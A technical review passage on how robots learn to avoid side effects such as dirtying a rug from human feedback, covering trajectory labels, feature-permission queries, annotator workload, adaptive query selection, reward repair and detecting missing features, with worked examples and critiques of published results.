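Suppose ten labelled trajectories go through a doorway and six of them continue over the rug. The doorway is harmless, but only four of the ten trajectories are safe, so its safety estimate is 0.4 and the robot avoids it. If the next twelve trajectories through the doorway all miss the rug, the estimate rises to 16/22, or about 0.73, and the robot can use the doorway again. Chirra and colleagues expect more data or shorter segments to reduce such mistakes, but they can guarantee there are none only when each segment is a single step.

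The mistakes err on the side of caution. An unsafe step makes every segment that contains it unsafe, so the method never labels that step safe. If the labels cover every state, a policy that stays within the limit on the learned cost therefore stays within it on the true cost. This caution lowers performance. In the Car Circle task, where the overestimate was relatively large, robots trained on whole-episode labels earned an average return of 9.4, while the best run of a standard method that knew the true costs earned 14.3.

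Whole-episode labels were usable in seven of the paper's eleven benchmark tasks. The other four contained small obstacles that the robot touched only briefly, so the researchers went back to labelling single steps. They did the same in a driving simulator, because an untrained car drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe and the car could have learned nothing from the labels. A script with access to the true costs served as the annotator throughout.

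Harm sometimes comes from repeating an action too often, not from any particular step. Chirra and colleagues assume that it always belongs to a particular step. Srivastava (2023), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose owner tolerates an occasional fast drive through a puddle but not frequent splashing.

As with the muddy doormat, fixed penalties for separate steps can't express such a rule. Suppose dirtying up to a quarter of a 16-cell rug is a mild side effect, with a total penalty of 5, and dirtying more is severe, with a total of 10. One dirty cell is mild, so the penalty per cell would have to be 5. Four dirty cells are also mild, but their penalties would add up to 20. A penalty of 1.25 per cell gives the right total for four cells but too low a total for one.

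In this case the annotator has to label the trajectory as a whole. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, give each trajectory one severity label, generally that of the worst effect in it. The robot then learns a finite state controller, a small machine with a handful of nodes that it uses as a memory. For the car, the procedure works like this:

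1. A labelling function turns each step into a few true-or-false statements: whether the car is in a puddle with pedestrians nearby, whether it is in a puddle without them, whether it is moving fast and whether it has reached its goal.
2. The controller moves from one node to another, with probabilities that depend on its current node and on those statements. The nodes can serve as a rough count of the splashes so far.
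3. When the trajectory ends, the controller outputs "none", "mild" or "severe".

The training data contain the statements and the final label but not the nodes. The researchers use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which nodes the controller probably passed through and adjusting the probabilities to fit those estimates.

To plan, the robot combines its own state with the controller's node, so that "in this cell" becomes "in this cell, having already splashed a lot". With eight nodes, there are eight times as many states. The robot then finds the policy with the best task reward, subject to its slack and a limit on how often each category of side effect may occur.

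In box-pushing with the quarter-of-the-rug rule, an eight-node controller trained on 75 trajectories predicted the right category for 91% of 305 new ones. With four nodes, accuracy was 67%. In driving, where the trajectories were longer and the rule was more complicated, a seven-node controller trained on 300 trajectories reached 89%. No people labelled this data. The researchers collected the trajectories with a policy that mostly pursued the task and sometimes acted at random.

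The 75 labels are far fewer than the 500 single-step queries, but each label covers an entire delivery, and the labelling function had already picked out the relevant statements. Srivastava and colleagues assume that someone provides this function. Without a statement about pedestrians, a car could not learn that splashing them is worse.

With a slack of 20% or more, the box-pushing robot caused no side effects in 10,000 simulated runs. At 15%, the planner found no policy that met the limits. The earlier ranked planner caused severe side effects in about 95% of runs, even with a slack of 25%.

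Most of that gap may have little to do with trajectory labels. The ranked planner also failed on side effects that belong to single steps, even when it had a perfect model of them. In one small test, wrapping the box would have protected the rug at a cost of 5, which was exactly the slack allowed. The ranked planner never wrapped it, because its slack rule applied state by state and, with a discount factor of 0.99, let it give up only 0.05 at a time. A fairer test of trajectory labels would give both methods the same whole-journey slack.

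The controller method applies to problems with a finite set of states, and Srivastava and colleagues leave continuous problems to future work. Low and colleagues, who also learn from labelled trajectories, report results in both discrete and continuous domains.

### Asking which features may change

A person can tell the robot which parts of the world it may change, instead of labelling its steps. "You may move the boxes but leave the carpet clean" covers every action in every state that would move a box or dirty the carpet. Zhang, Durfee and Singh divide the state features into three sets in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. The robot may change free features, must never change locked ones, and doesn't yet know whether it may change the rest.

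The planner treats these answers as constraints rather than penalties. It excludes every policy that could reach a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value, so the robot may not change an unlabelled feature. Anand and Saisubramanian's robots instead assume that an action is harmless until feedback indicates otherwise. Without labels, they might ruin a carpet that a robot using this planner would leave alone.

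Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious, so the robot first works out which ones could affect its plan. In the paper's example, it has to turn off a switch. The shortest route dirties a carpet. Two others each require moving one of two boxes and opening a door, and a longer one requires only opening the door. The robot first plans as if it may change every unknown feature, and notes which ones its plan would change. It then rules out changing different combinations of those features and plans again, adding any new features that come up, until it has checked every combination. None of its plans involve a third box or another door, so it has no reason to ask about them.

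If the robot may interrupt the user only once, with a question about a limited number of features, it picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose it knows a safe route of 14 steps. Dirtying the carpet would shorten this to 8, moving a box would shorten it to 10, and it can ask about only one of them. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that it may not dirty the carpet but could have moved the box. It then takes 14 steps when asking about the box would have led to 10, a regret of 4. If it asks about the box, the worst case is the reverse, with a regret of 14 − 8 = 6, so it should ask about the carpet. In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets on a small grid, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues found questions as good as those found by an exhaustive search. Its advantage over simpler ways of choosing was greatest when it could ask about four of ten relevant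 carpets.

That method improves a safe route the robot already has. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot starts without one. It is given the probability that each feature is free, and it asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

One of their examples has two possible routes, which can be pictured as sharing a door and each requiring a different box to be moved. The door is free with probability 0.5 and each box with probability 0.6. A robot that asks about the door first can stop if it is locked. Otherwise it asks about one box, and about the other only if the first is locked. The expected number of questions is 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7. Starting with a box takes 2.24 questions on average, even though a box is more likely to be free, because the robot will usually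 have to ask about the door anyway.

A few answers about features can replace a very large number of labels for single steps, but they contain no information about severity. If both the carpet and the doormat are locked and every route crosses one of them, the robot can't choose the doormat as the lesser harm, so it reports that it has no safe policy.

A "free" or "locked" label also leaves out conditions. An owner may let the robot open a door if it closes the door afterwards, or leave inside doors open as long as the outside doors stay shut. The 2018 paper shows how to ask about the first kind of permission by treating a door as "revertible", meaning it must be back in its original position by the end. Each refinement gives the robot more possible questions to consider.

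### Six labels instead of 500

A person could also label combinations of features, which would keep the severity information without repeating the same answer for every cell of the rug. The box-pushing simulation has only six combinations of pushing and surface, so six labels would determine the penalty in every cell of all five layouts, whereas the robot needed about 500 random queries to do well.

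Random queries are inefficient here because they rarely hit the combinations that matter. The grid has 225 cells, and the robot can be in each one with or without the box. If a rug covered nine cells, pushing the box on the rug would account for 2% of the states, and the robot would need about 150 random queries for a 95% chance of hitting one of them at least once. Most of the other answers would repeat that a robot without the box does no harm.

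Other simulated domains are just as small. The driving simulation has at most eight combinations of speed, puddle and pedestrian. Anand and Saisubramanian list three valid combinations for outdoor navigation, three for the vase domain and four for another box-pushing task. They use the features to group similar states before sampling from each group. This is a step towards labelling combinations, but the robot still asks about individual states.

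Labelling combinations becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Leaving out combinations that seem irrelevant is risky. In the second box-pushing task, the robot can avoid side effects by wrapping the box before pushing it through a hazard zone. But a wrapped box in a hazard zone isn't among the four combinations the paper lists, so a robot with labels for only those four would have to guess whether wrapping helps.

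The annotator also has to understand each combination, which Zhang and colleagues state as an assumption of their feature queries. Most owners wouldn't know what "pushing on surface type 2" means, so the robot would have to show them an example. They might then respond to something in the example other than the combination, such as the rug being an heirloom.

Finally, the features have to capture everything that affects severity. When Saisubramanian and colleagues trained their box-pushing robot without the surface feature, it became worse at avoiding side effects. Only two combinations were left, pushing and not pushing, and no single label for "pushing" is correct. Labels for 500 random states would at least conflict, which would be a sign that the model lacks something, but no conflict can appear when each combination gets only one label.

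## What labels cost annotators and how to spend a limited budget

A robot that asks about random states may need 500 answers to learn what it could learn from six well-chosen ones. This hardly matters when a program simulates the annotator, but a person would probably give up long before the 500th question. The robot therefore needs a measure of how much effort each answer takes, and a way to learn as much as possible from the effort a person is willing to give.

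### How to measure effort

Researchers most often measure annotators' effort by counting their answers. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies in which people's feedback trained a robot. Eight counted the answers people gave, and five measured mental workload, typically with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which people rate how demanding a task was.

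Counting feedback makes methods easy to compare, but it gives a click the same weight as a physical demonstration, regardless of the work involved. Timing each answer helps but still leaves out the time a person spends watching. Suppose a delivery takes 40 steps at two seconds each, and the annotator intervenes once. That counts as one correction but takes 80 seconds of attention, enough time to answer 16 yes-or-no questions at five seconds each. Anand and Saisubramanian call this need for constant guidance a limitation of corrections, even though corrections worked well with little feedback in their simulations.

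A workload questionnaire can measure the effort of watching as well as answering. In a study with a robot arm, Anand and Saisubramanian had 30 people practise four query formats and rate the workload of each from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). Approval averaged 2.11 and demonstrations, in which people guided the arm by hand, averaged 2.62. This was the only significant difference between formats. Even demonstrations were rated as light work, but participants had practised on only four queries in each format, so the ratings are little evidence of how they would feel after 400. The study didn't include severity labels, so it didn't measure the extra effort of choosing between "mild" and "severe".

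### Asking people or waiting for them

Coroiu and colleagues also tested whether the robot or the person should start the feedback exchange. In a virtual-reality workshop, participants sorted crates while a humanoid robot brought new ones and took the sorted ones to a conveyor belt, crossing the paths of two other robots. A pop-up asked whether the robot had kept enough distance from others, and participants answered with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For 21 participants, the pop-up appeared after every third crate the robot took to the belt. The other 23 opened it whenever they wanted. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes.

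Prompted participants gave more answers, 9.2 on average compared with 5.2. The researchers found no credible difference in workload or in time per answer, and concluded that prompting produced more data without additional effort. That is a little too strong, because their 95% interval for the difference in workload, −0.78 to 0.48 on a normalised scale, is consistent with a moderate difference in either direction.

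The extra answers were also less informative. About 93% of prompted answers were positive, compared with 78% of volunteered ones. Multiplying the remaining shares by the average number of answers gives roughly 0.6 objections per prompted participant and 1.2 per volunteer. Volunteers would therefore have given a robot more objections to learn from, even though they answered less often. Volunteered answers also matched how safe people said they had felt in a questionnaire afterwards, while prompted answers hardly did.

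Coroiu and colleagues attribute this mainly to timing. A robot that came too close while someone was sorting might be behaving well by the time the pop-up appeared. They also point out two weaknesses in their design. The pop-up appeared when a delivery was completed, which may have encouraged approval, and the robots stopped automatically before a collision, so the distance was always technically "sufficient".

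Waiting for annotators to volunteer feedback has its own drawbacks. The researchers excluded four people who gave no feedback. They don't say which group these people were in, but a form is easier to forget when it doesn't interrupt your work. Silence is also ambiguous. If a robot treats it as approval, it will wrongly count damage as approved when the annotator just didn't see it.

### How far to trust the answers

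Anand and Saisubramanian assume that any feedback given is accurate. Their simulated annotator never presents a harmful action as safe. Its answers vary only because it chooses at random among safe actions, favouring the more valuable ones.

Annotators make mistakes, and the remedy depends on whether the mistakes are random. If they are, asking for several independent labels helps. If someone mistakes a severe effect for a mild one 30% of the time, the majority of five independent labels is wrong only about 16% of the time, but collecting them takes five questions instead of one. The random forest does something similar when it pools labels from states with the same features. Numerical ratings can be averaged. If a person's ratings of the same push typically vary by three points around the true penalty, the average of nine independent ratings typically varies by one, at the expense of eight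 more questions.

Asking more questions doesn't correct a consistent bias. An annotator who thinks scratches are trivial will label every scratch "mild", however many the robot asks about. The prompted participants' approvals may reflect such a bias, since the timing and wording of the question both encouraged a thumbs-up. Anand and Saisubramanian acknowledge that biased feedback can mislead the robot, and they leave correcting it to future work.

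Annotators can disagree without either being wrong, since owners differ in what they will tolerate. The robot arm study can't measure how common such disagreement is, because the researchers decided in advance which collisions were mild and which were severe. With yes-or-no answers, annotators don't have to separate mild from severe, but Coroiu and colleagues note that the robot needs more of these answers because they are less detailed.

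### Choosing which states to ask about

Anand and Saisubramanian's method, adaptive feedback selection, chooses both the states to ask about and the query format. It starts with a model of the annotator that gives each format f a cost C(f), representing time or mental effort, and a probability ψ(f) that the person will answer. An expert can set these figures, or the robot can learn them from the person beforehand. The figures are the same in every state, so the model can't represent someone who would gladly correct the robot near a vase but not in an empty corridor. The researchers say the method could allow for such differences, but that accurate figures might be hard to obtain.

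The robot then works in rounds:

1. It groups states with similar features into clusters.
2. It draws a batch of states, taking more from clusters where its predictions were recently wrong.
3. It scores each format and asks about the whole batch in the format with the highest score.
4. If the person answers, it converts the answers into severity labels and retrains its random forest.
5. It updates its records for the clusters and the format, subtracts the cost from the query budget, and starts again.

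It stops when the budget runs out or when its predictions match the labels closely enough.

In the outdoor navigation domain, three clusters are enough to separate concrete, dry grass and grass with a puddle. Each batch includes at least one state from every cluster. If puddles cover 2% of the map and the robot asks about ten states at a time, random sampling would include a puddle in fewer than one batch in five, whereas sampling from these clusters would include one every time.

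To find out where its predictions were wrong, the robot compares two distributions over the labels "none", "mild" and "severe". For a given state, p̂ is the share of actions with each label in the feedback data, and q̂ is the share with each label in the forest's predictions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

D(p̂ ‖ q̂) = Σ p̂(l) log(p̂(l) / q̂(l)), summed over the three labels l.

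The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. In the published version's example, the robot predicted that all four actions in a state were harmless, so q̂ = (1, 0, 0). The annotator then disapproved of one action, so p̂ = (0.75, 0, 0.25). The formula gives an infinite divergence here because it divides 0.25 by 0, so a working program has to replace the zeros with a small number. If q̂ becomes (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the divergence is about 0.60.

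The robot averages the divergence over the states it last drew from each cluster, then divides the next batch among the clusters in proportion to these averages. If the averages for three clusters are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.28, a batch of ten has one state from the first, two from the second and seven from the third. States with a high divergence are called critical states.

This calculation uses the new labels but the old predictions. After retraining, the forest may reproduce the labels perfectly, and the divergence would no longer show where the robot's earlier predictions were wrong.

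Counting labels in this way can miss errors. Suppose the robot predicts that moving north is severe and every other move is harmless, but the severe move is actually south. Both distributions are (0.75, 0, 0.25), so the divergence is zero even though the robot is wrong about both moves. The formula in the preprint avoids this problem by comparing labels action by action.

### Choosing the format

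The robot also keeps a figure V for each format. V_f is the average divergence between labels and predictions after the robot has retrained on answers in format f. As the preprint sets it out, the score is:

score(f) = ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

Here t is the current round number, n_f is how many times the person has answered in format f, and ε is a small constant that keeps the second term finite for a format the person hasn't used yet. The published version uses the same quantities and definition of V_f.

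The first term favours formats that take annotators little effort and are likely to get an answer. Anand and Saisubramanian don't explain why it divides by V_f, and they call V_f "information gain", which suggests that larger values are better. The most likely reason is that the robot calculates V_f after training. A small V_f then means that the forest can reproduce the answers, so the format is easy to learn from, while a large V_f means that the robot still gets those states wrong despite the annotator's effort. If the robot calculated the divergence before training, a large value would mean that the answers contained a lot of new information, and multiplying by it would make more sense.

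The second term favours formats the robot has seldom used. Suppose an annotator answers 90% of approval queries, at a cost of 1, and 60% of requests for corrections, at a cost of 3. After seven rounds of approvals and two of corrections, V_f is 0.5 for approvals and 0.2 for corrections. In the tenth round, approvals score 1.8 + 0.57 = 2.37 and corrections score 1.0 + 1.07 = 2.07, so the robot asks for approvals. If V_f for corrections were 0.1, they would score 3.07 and the robot would ask for corrections.

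The choice also depends on the units of cost. If the designer had written the original costs as 10 and 30, the first term would shrink to a tenth of its size and the second would stay the same. Approvals would score 0.75 and corrections 1.17, so the robot would switch to corrections even though nothing about the annotator had changed.

A format can score well without teaching the robot anything. If the annotator approves a batch of actions that the robot already predicted were harmless, the labels match the predictions, V_f falls almost to zero and the score rises sharply. Asking about critical states reduces this risk, because the robot has recently made errors there.

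The robot can use the same divergence to decide when to stop asking for labels. In the three simulated domains of the published version, this rule used fewer queries than a fixed budget of 400 and worked about as well. But the rule compares the robot's predictions with the labels it has collected, so the robot could stop even if the annotator kept making the same mistake.

### Results in simulation

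The preprint tests the method in four domains: outdoor navigation, a room of vases, box-pushing with hazard zones, and Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. It compares the method with alternatives that include always using the least demanding format, always using the format the person is most likely to answer, and choosing states at random. Another alternative, reward inference, chooses formats by estimating how rationally the person responds in each. Anand and Saisubramanian report that adaptive selection reduced side effects at least as well as these alternatives.

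For the three domains with simulated feedback, the table gives the average cost of reaching the goal.

| Domain | Robot ignores side effects | Robot knows the true penalties | Adaptive feedback selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor navigation | 36.1 | 51.4 | 49.2 |
| Vases | 36.0 | 54.5 | 63.0 |
| Box-pushing | 39.8 | 44.6 | 46.2 |

In navigation and box-pushing, the robot using adaptive selection performed about as well as a robot that knew the true penalties. In the vase domain it performed about 16% worse. One possible reason is that it records a plain disapproval as "severe", so it may take a longer detour to avoid a mild breakage than the true penalty justifies.

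The researchers also tested formats singly and in pairs. Used alone, demonstrations and rankings were less effective than corrections, but rankings improved when combined with corrections. Order also mattered, since demonstrations worked better before corrections in box-pushing but after them in the vase domain. A designer would struggle to predict this, which is a good reason to let the robot choose the format as it learns.

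### Why severity labels added so little

Severity labels added little to plain approval in these tests, even when side effects were unavoidable. In the 2022 simulations by Saisubramanian and colleagues, however, strict approval did worse in such cases.

The newer planner adds the penalty to the task cost instead of ranking the two as the older one did, but it still needs severity labels. In the earlier choice between 10 steps with two severe cells and 11 steps with three mild ones, the true totals are 30 and 26. If every disapproval counts as 10, the totals become 30 and 41, and the robot takes the more damaging route.

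The number of queries might explain more of the difference. Severity is useful only once the robot has found the harmful states, and with both kinds of approval it needed many queries to find them. The 2022 experiments ran to 7,000 queries, while the graphs in the published version of the newer work cover budgets of 400 to 2,500. An advantage that appears only after more queries could be missing from the newer results.

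Mixing formats can also lead the robot to learn the wrong severity. Suppose it has six plain disapprovals of crossing dry grass and four labels that call it "mild". The robot records the plain disapprovals as "severe", so most of its data is wrong. This fits another finding in the preprint, that a robot using both kinds of approval needed significantly more samples to learn the severities. Recording a plain disapproval as "mild or severe" would avoid the conflict.

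A better test would use layouts where the mildest route isn't the one with the fewest harmful steps, and give both formats the same amount of annotator time.

### The study with a robot arm

The preprint has no human study, but the version published in February 2026 includes one. Thirty people aged 18 to 72 trained a Kinova arm to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box to separate bins on a table with obstacles. Hitting a fragile object was a mild side effect when the arm carried the toy but severe when it carried the box. Hitting a sturdy object with the box was also mild.

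Participants could approve or disapprove of an action, correct it, choose the safer of two actions, or demonstrate a safe one. They couldn't label severity, so the study tests how the robot chooses its questions, not whether severity labels help. Before the main trials, participants rated how likely they were to answer in each format and how much effort each took, and the robot's values for ψ and C came from these ratings. Each participant then trained the arm under all four methods in the table, in an order that varied between participants. Standard errors are in brackets.

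| Method | Average penalty | Workload (1–7) | Perceived competence (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive feedback selection | 3.83 (1.21) | 2.34 (0.12) | 7.04 (0.32) |
| Reward inference | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.64 (0.19) | 6.68 (0.32) |
| Adaptive states, demonstrations only | 10.50 (0.37) | 2.56 (0.19) | 5.88 (0.30) |
| Adaptive formats, random states | 11.55 (1.57) | 2.26 (0.15) | 5.88 (0.32) |

Choosing states at random tripled the average penalty for about the same workload. The comparison with demonstrations is less informative, because demonstrations did poorly in the simulations and people found them the most demanding format. Corrections alone would have been a stronger baseline.

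Adaptive selection's advantage over reward inference is uncertain. Anand and Saisubramanian report no significance test for the penalties, and the difference of 1.17 is smaller than the standard error of adaptive selection's average. If the standard errors are calculated across the 30 participants, adaptive selection's penalties had a standard deviation of about 6.6 around an average of 3.83. Some penalties must then have been well above 5, the score of every robot trained with reward inference. So adaptive selection would have left some people with a safer robot than reward inference did and others with a more harmful one.

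The evidence that adaptive selection reduces workload is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests, because the only significant difference in workload was between random states and reward inference. People rated the adaptively trained robot as significantly more competent than the robots trained with random states or with demonstrations only, but not more competent than the one trained with reward inference. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the adaptively trained robot's questions an average of 3.79 for how well the formats suited them and 3.14 for how well the chosen states matched their own view of what was important. Both averages are below the midpoint, although the paper describes them as favourable.

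### The best format depends on the budget

A robot that can ask only five questions should choose them differently from one that can ask 5,000. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines how far each kind of feedback narrows down the rewards a person could have in mind. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, so each answer rules out some sets of weights.

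With five queries of each kind, demonstrations ruled out the most, because a demonstrated action implies that none of the alternatives was better. A comparison between two trajectories gives only one constraint. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, since they can rank any two trajectories, including bad ones that nobody would demonstrate. This analysis counts every answer as one query, so it doesn't account for the extra effort of a demonstration.

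Larian and colleagues also show that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. If every route over a rug also crosses a doormat, a robot can't learn from comparisons of whole routes whether the owner cares about the rug or the doormat. Their algorithm first selects environments that complement each other, then selects feedback within them that takes the teacher little effort. With the same budget, the resulting rewards worked better in new environments than rewards learned from uniformly chosen feedback. But the algorithm is designed for a teacher who already knows the right reward, which a robot choosing its own questions does not know.

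### Using comparisons to repair an existing reward

Comparisons go further if the robot doesn't have to learn the whole reward from them. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a reward that a person has written and learn a correction to it. In their method, preference-based reward repair, the reward for moving from state s to state s′ through action a is:

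r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here r_proxy is the original reward and g is the correction, which starts at zero. A correction suits side effects because the original reward for delivering a box scores the delivery correctly and needs correcting only for the rug.

The robot plans with the current reward and compares the resulting trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as an older controller or an imitation of human behaviour. An annotator says which trajectory in each pair is better. The robot then adjusts g to minimise a loss with three parts:

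L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

L_pref is small when the corrected reward ranks trajectories as the annotator does. L⁺ discourages any correction to pairs that the original reward ranked correctly. L⁻ applies to the remaining pairs and discourages changes to the preferred trajectory's reward, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the rejected one. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the robot collects more pairs that the original reward ranked correctly.

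Suppose the route over the rug takes 10 steps, the reference route takes 14, and an untried route that also avoids the rug takes 12. The original rewards are −10, −14 and −12. The annotator prefers the reference route to the one over the rug. If the robot satisfies this preference by lowering the rug route's reward to −15, the 12-step route becomes the best available. If it instead raises the reference route's reward to −9, it will take that route and never discover the shorter clean one. The robot can also learn from the annotator's answer that a clean rug is worth four extra steps, which it couldn't learn from a severity label.

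Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulated lockdown policy, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small tomato-watering grid. After two updates, the method did better than every alternative except in traffic, where it matched a standard method that learns the whole reward from comparisons. One alternative also corrected the existing reward, but compared only its own trajectories, choosing pairs for which its predictions were uncertain. In the tomato grid, it kept refining its reward around a sprinkler and never explored the tomatoes elsewhere.

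A program supplied all the preferences. Each update used 361 comparisons in the tomato grid and in traffic, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for lockdowns. At an optimistic five seconds each, 361 comparisons would take a person half an hour and 6,241 almost nine hours. The counts are high because the researchers compared every trajectory from one policy with every trajectory from the other. The 361 comparisons involve only 38 trajectories, 19 from each policy. If the trajectories differed mainly in their side effects, an annotator could rank many of the pairs by giving each of the 38 trajectories a severity label. Pairs with the same label would remain tied.

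The repair can also stop too early. In an example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the robot's policy becomes better than the reference policy but is still not the best one. The original reward now ranks the two policies correctly, so L⁺ discourages further changes and the robot keeps its policy. If the reference route dirties half a rug, for instance, a robot that dirties a quarter of it will win every comparison and may never learn to avoid the rug. Their theoretical version can explore further in such cases, but their experiments omitted this because it is intractable in complex domains.

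Like a severity label, the correction g can't attach a penalty to the rug if the robot's model has no feature for it.

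## How a robot can tell that it lacks a feature

When a robot has no feature for rugs, an annotator's accurate labels for pushing a box seem to contradict one another. This apparent contradiction is the main clue that the robot's model is missing something.

### Correct labels that contradict each other

Suppose the robot records only whether it is pushing the box. An annotator, who can see the floor, labels seven states:

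| Surface | Pushing the box? | Severity label | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rug | Yes | Severe | 10 |
| Doormat | Yes | Mild | 5 |
| Bare floor | Yes | None | 0 |
| Bare floor | Yes | None | 0 |
| Bare floor | Yes | None | 0 |
| Rug | No | None | 0 |
| Bare floor | No | None | 0 |

The robot's model has no equivalent of the first column, so a random forest trained to predict penalties will predict a penalty of about 3 for every push, the average of the first five rows (15 / 5).

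This is worse than having no penalty at all. Suppose the direct route takes ten pushes, four of them on the rug, and a detour takes fourteen, all on bare floor. The true penalties are 40 and 0, but the learned ones are 30 and 42. The robot therefore rates the detour as more harmful and crosses the rug however much slack its owner allows. In effect, it has learned a second penalty for distance. A forest that predicts categories would instead treat every push as harmless, since "none" is the most common label for pushing.

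More labels would only make the robot more confident in a penalty of 3, which is wrong for the rug, the doormat and the bare floor.

Saisubramanian and colleagues found that their box-pushing robot did worse without the surface feature, and they ran the same test in their driving simulation. They removed puddles and pedestrians from the features used for learning, which left only the car's speed. The car also became worse at avoiding side effects, both with simulated annotators and with autonomous exploration.

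The car can learn from speed alone that driving slowly is safer, because driving fast sometimes splashes water and driving slowly never does. But driving slowly everywhere would double the task cost, and the slack in these experiments was typically within 15% of that cost. If the slack allows three slow moves, the car has no reason to make them at the three puddles instead of on dry road.

Contradictory labels don't prove that a feature is missing, because an annotator who often mislabels states would produce the same pattern.

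### Measuring how well known features explain a person

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the robot a numerical measure of how well it can explain what a person does. The hypothesis space is the set of all rewards the robot can build from its known features. The paper extends a method for physical corrections from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) to full demonstrations.

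The method assumes that people usually choose trajectories with a low cost by their own standards, but not always the lowest. The robot represents the cost of a trajectory ζ as C_θ(ζ) = θ · Φ(ζ), where Φ(ζ) lists the total of each known feature along the trajectory and θ gives the weight of each feature. The probability that a person chooses ζ is then:

P(ζ | θ, β) = exp(−β C_θ(ζ)) / Σ exp(−β C_θ(ζ′)), summed over the trajectories ζ′ the person could have chosen.

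The number β measures how closely the person's choices follow the cost. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very high values they almost always take the cheapest trajectory. Many earlier methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with θ, starting from a belief b(θ, β) and updating it after each demonstration:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(ζ | θ, β) b(θ, β)

If the most probable β is below a threshold ε for every θ, no weighting of the known features explains the demonstration well, and the robot can stop and ask for clarification. This test works only if every θ has the same length, because doubling θ and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

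Suppose the owner pushes the box round the rug in 14 steps, when the direct route takes 10 steps, four of them on the rug. If the number of steps is the robot's only feature, the probability of the longer route is 1 / (1 + exp(4β)). This is highest at β = 0, where it equals one half, so the robot's best explanation is that the owner chose between the routes at random. If the robot also has a feature for steps on the rug and puts all the weight on it, the probability becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−4β)). This is 0.98 at β = 1, so a high β fits well and the robot can explain the owner's choice.

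The example assumes that a longer route is never better just for being longer. Otherwise the robot could explain the detour as a preference for longer routes. The more rewards a robot can represent, the more likely a wrong one will fit the behaviour it observes. Bobu and colleagues also kept the weights positive in their experiments with demonstrations, for practical reasons.

A correction, such as a push on a robot's arm, needs a faster calculation because the robot has to respond while it is moving. The robot compares the person's push u with u\*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

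β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight the person is assumed to put on their own effort. Suppose a person pushes an arm with seven joints, the push has size 5, and λ = 1. If the smallest equivalent push has size 4.9, the estimate is about 3.5, and the person was probably trying to change a feature the robot has. If a push of size 1 would have been enough, the estimate is about 0.15. Most of the person's effort had no effect on any known feature, which suggests that they were trying to change something else.

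### Tests with a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for how efficiently it moved and for its distance from the table and from the laptop. It compared 19 weightings of these features and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weighting with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its belief was spread over all the weightings at the lowest values of β. The method therefore distinguished a known feature from a missing one.

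To test corrections, the researchers had 12 more people each push the arm once while it followed a fixed path. They then ran the method on the recordings with different sets of features. The estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was trying to correct.

A further study with 12 participants tested a robot that learned from such corrections as it moved. Instead of using a hard threshold, the robot estimated the probability that its features explained a push, and changed its weights less when this probability was low. The study compared this robot with one that assumed that its features explained every push. When the missing feature was the angle of the cup, for example, the second robot could change its weight on distance from the table instead, and its path would start to oscillate.

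On tasks with a missing feature, the cautious robot came significantly closer to the desired behaviour. On tasks where the robot had the right feature, the two robots did about equally well. Participants also reported significantly less unwanted learning from the cautious robot, but no significant difference in whether it did the task as they wanted. This makes sense, because discounting a correction about the angle of the cup doesn't teach the robot to hold it upright.

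In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), if the estimate β̂ is below ε, the robot asks for feature traces, learns a new feature from them and adds it to the model with a weight of zero. It then uses the original correction, which it can now interpret, to update the weight. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) keeps the same rule for corrections.

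### A missing feature or a careless person

A low β means the person's behaviour looks random given the robot's features. This could be because a feature is missing or because the person was careless. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a faulty model of how people behave.

Their own experiments include a mild case. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, the mathematically best path went straight down and then skimmed the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually, because this felt more natural. The robot had the right feature, but each demonstration looked noisy on its own, and the robot identified the right weighting only after combining all 12.

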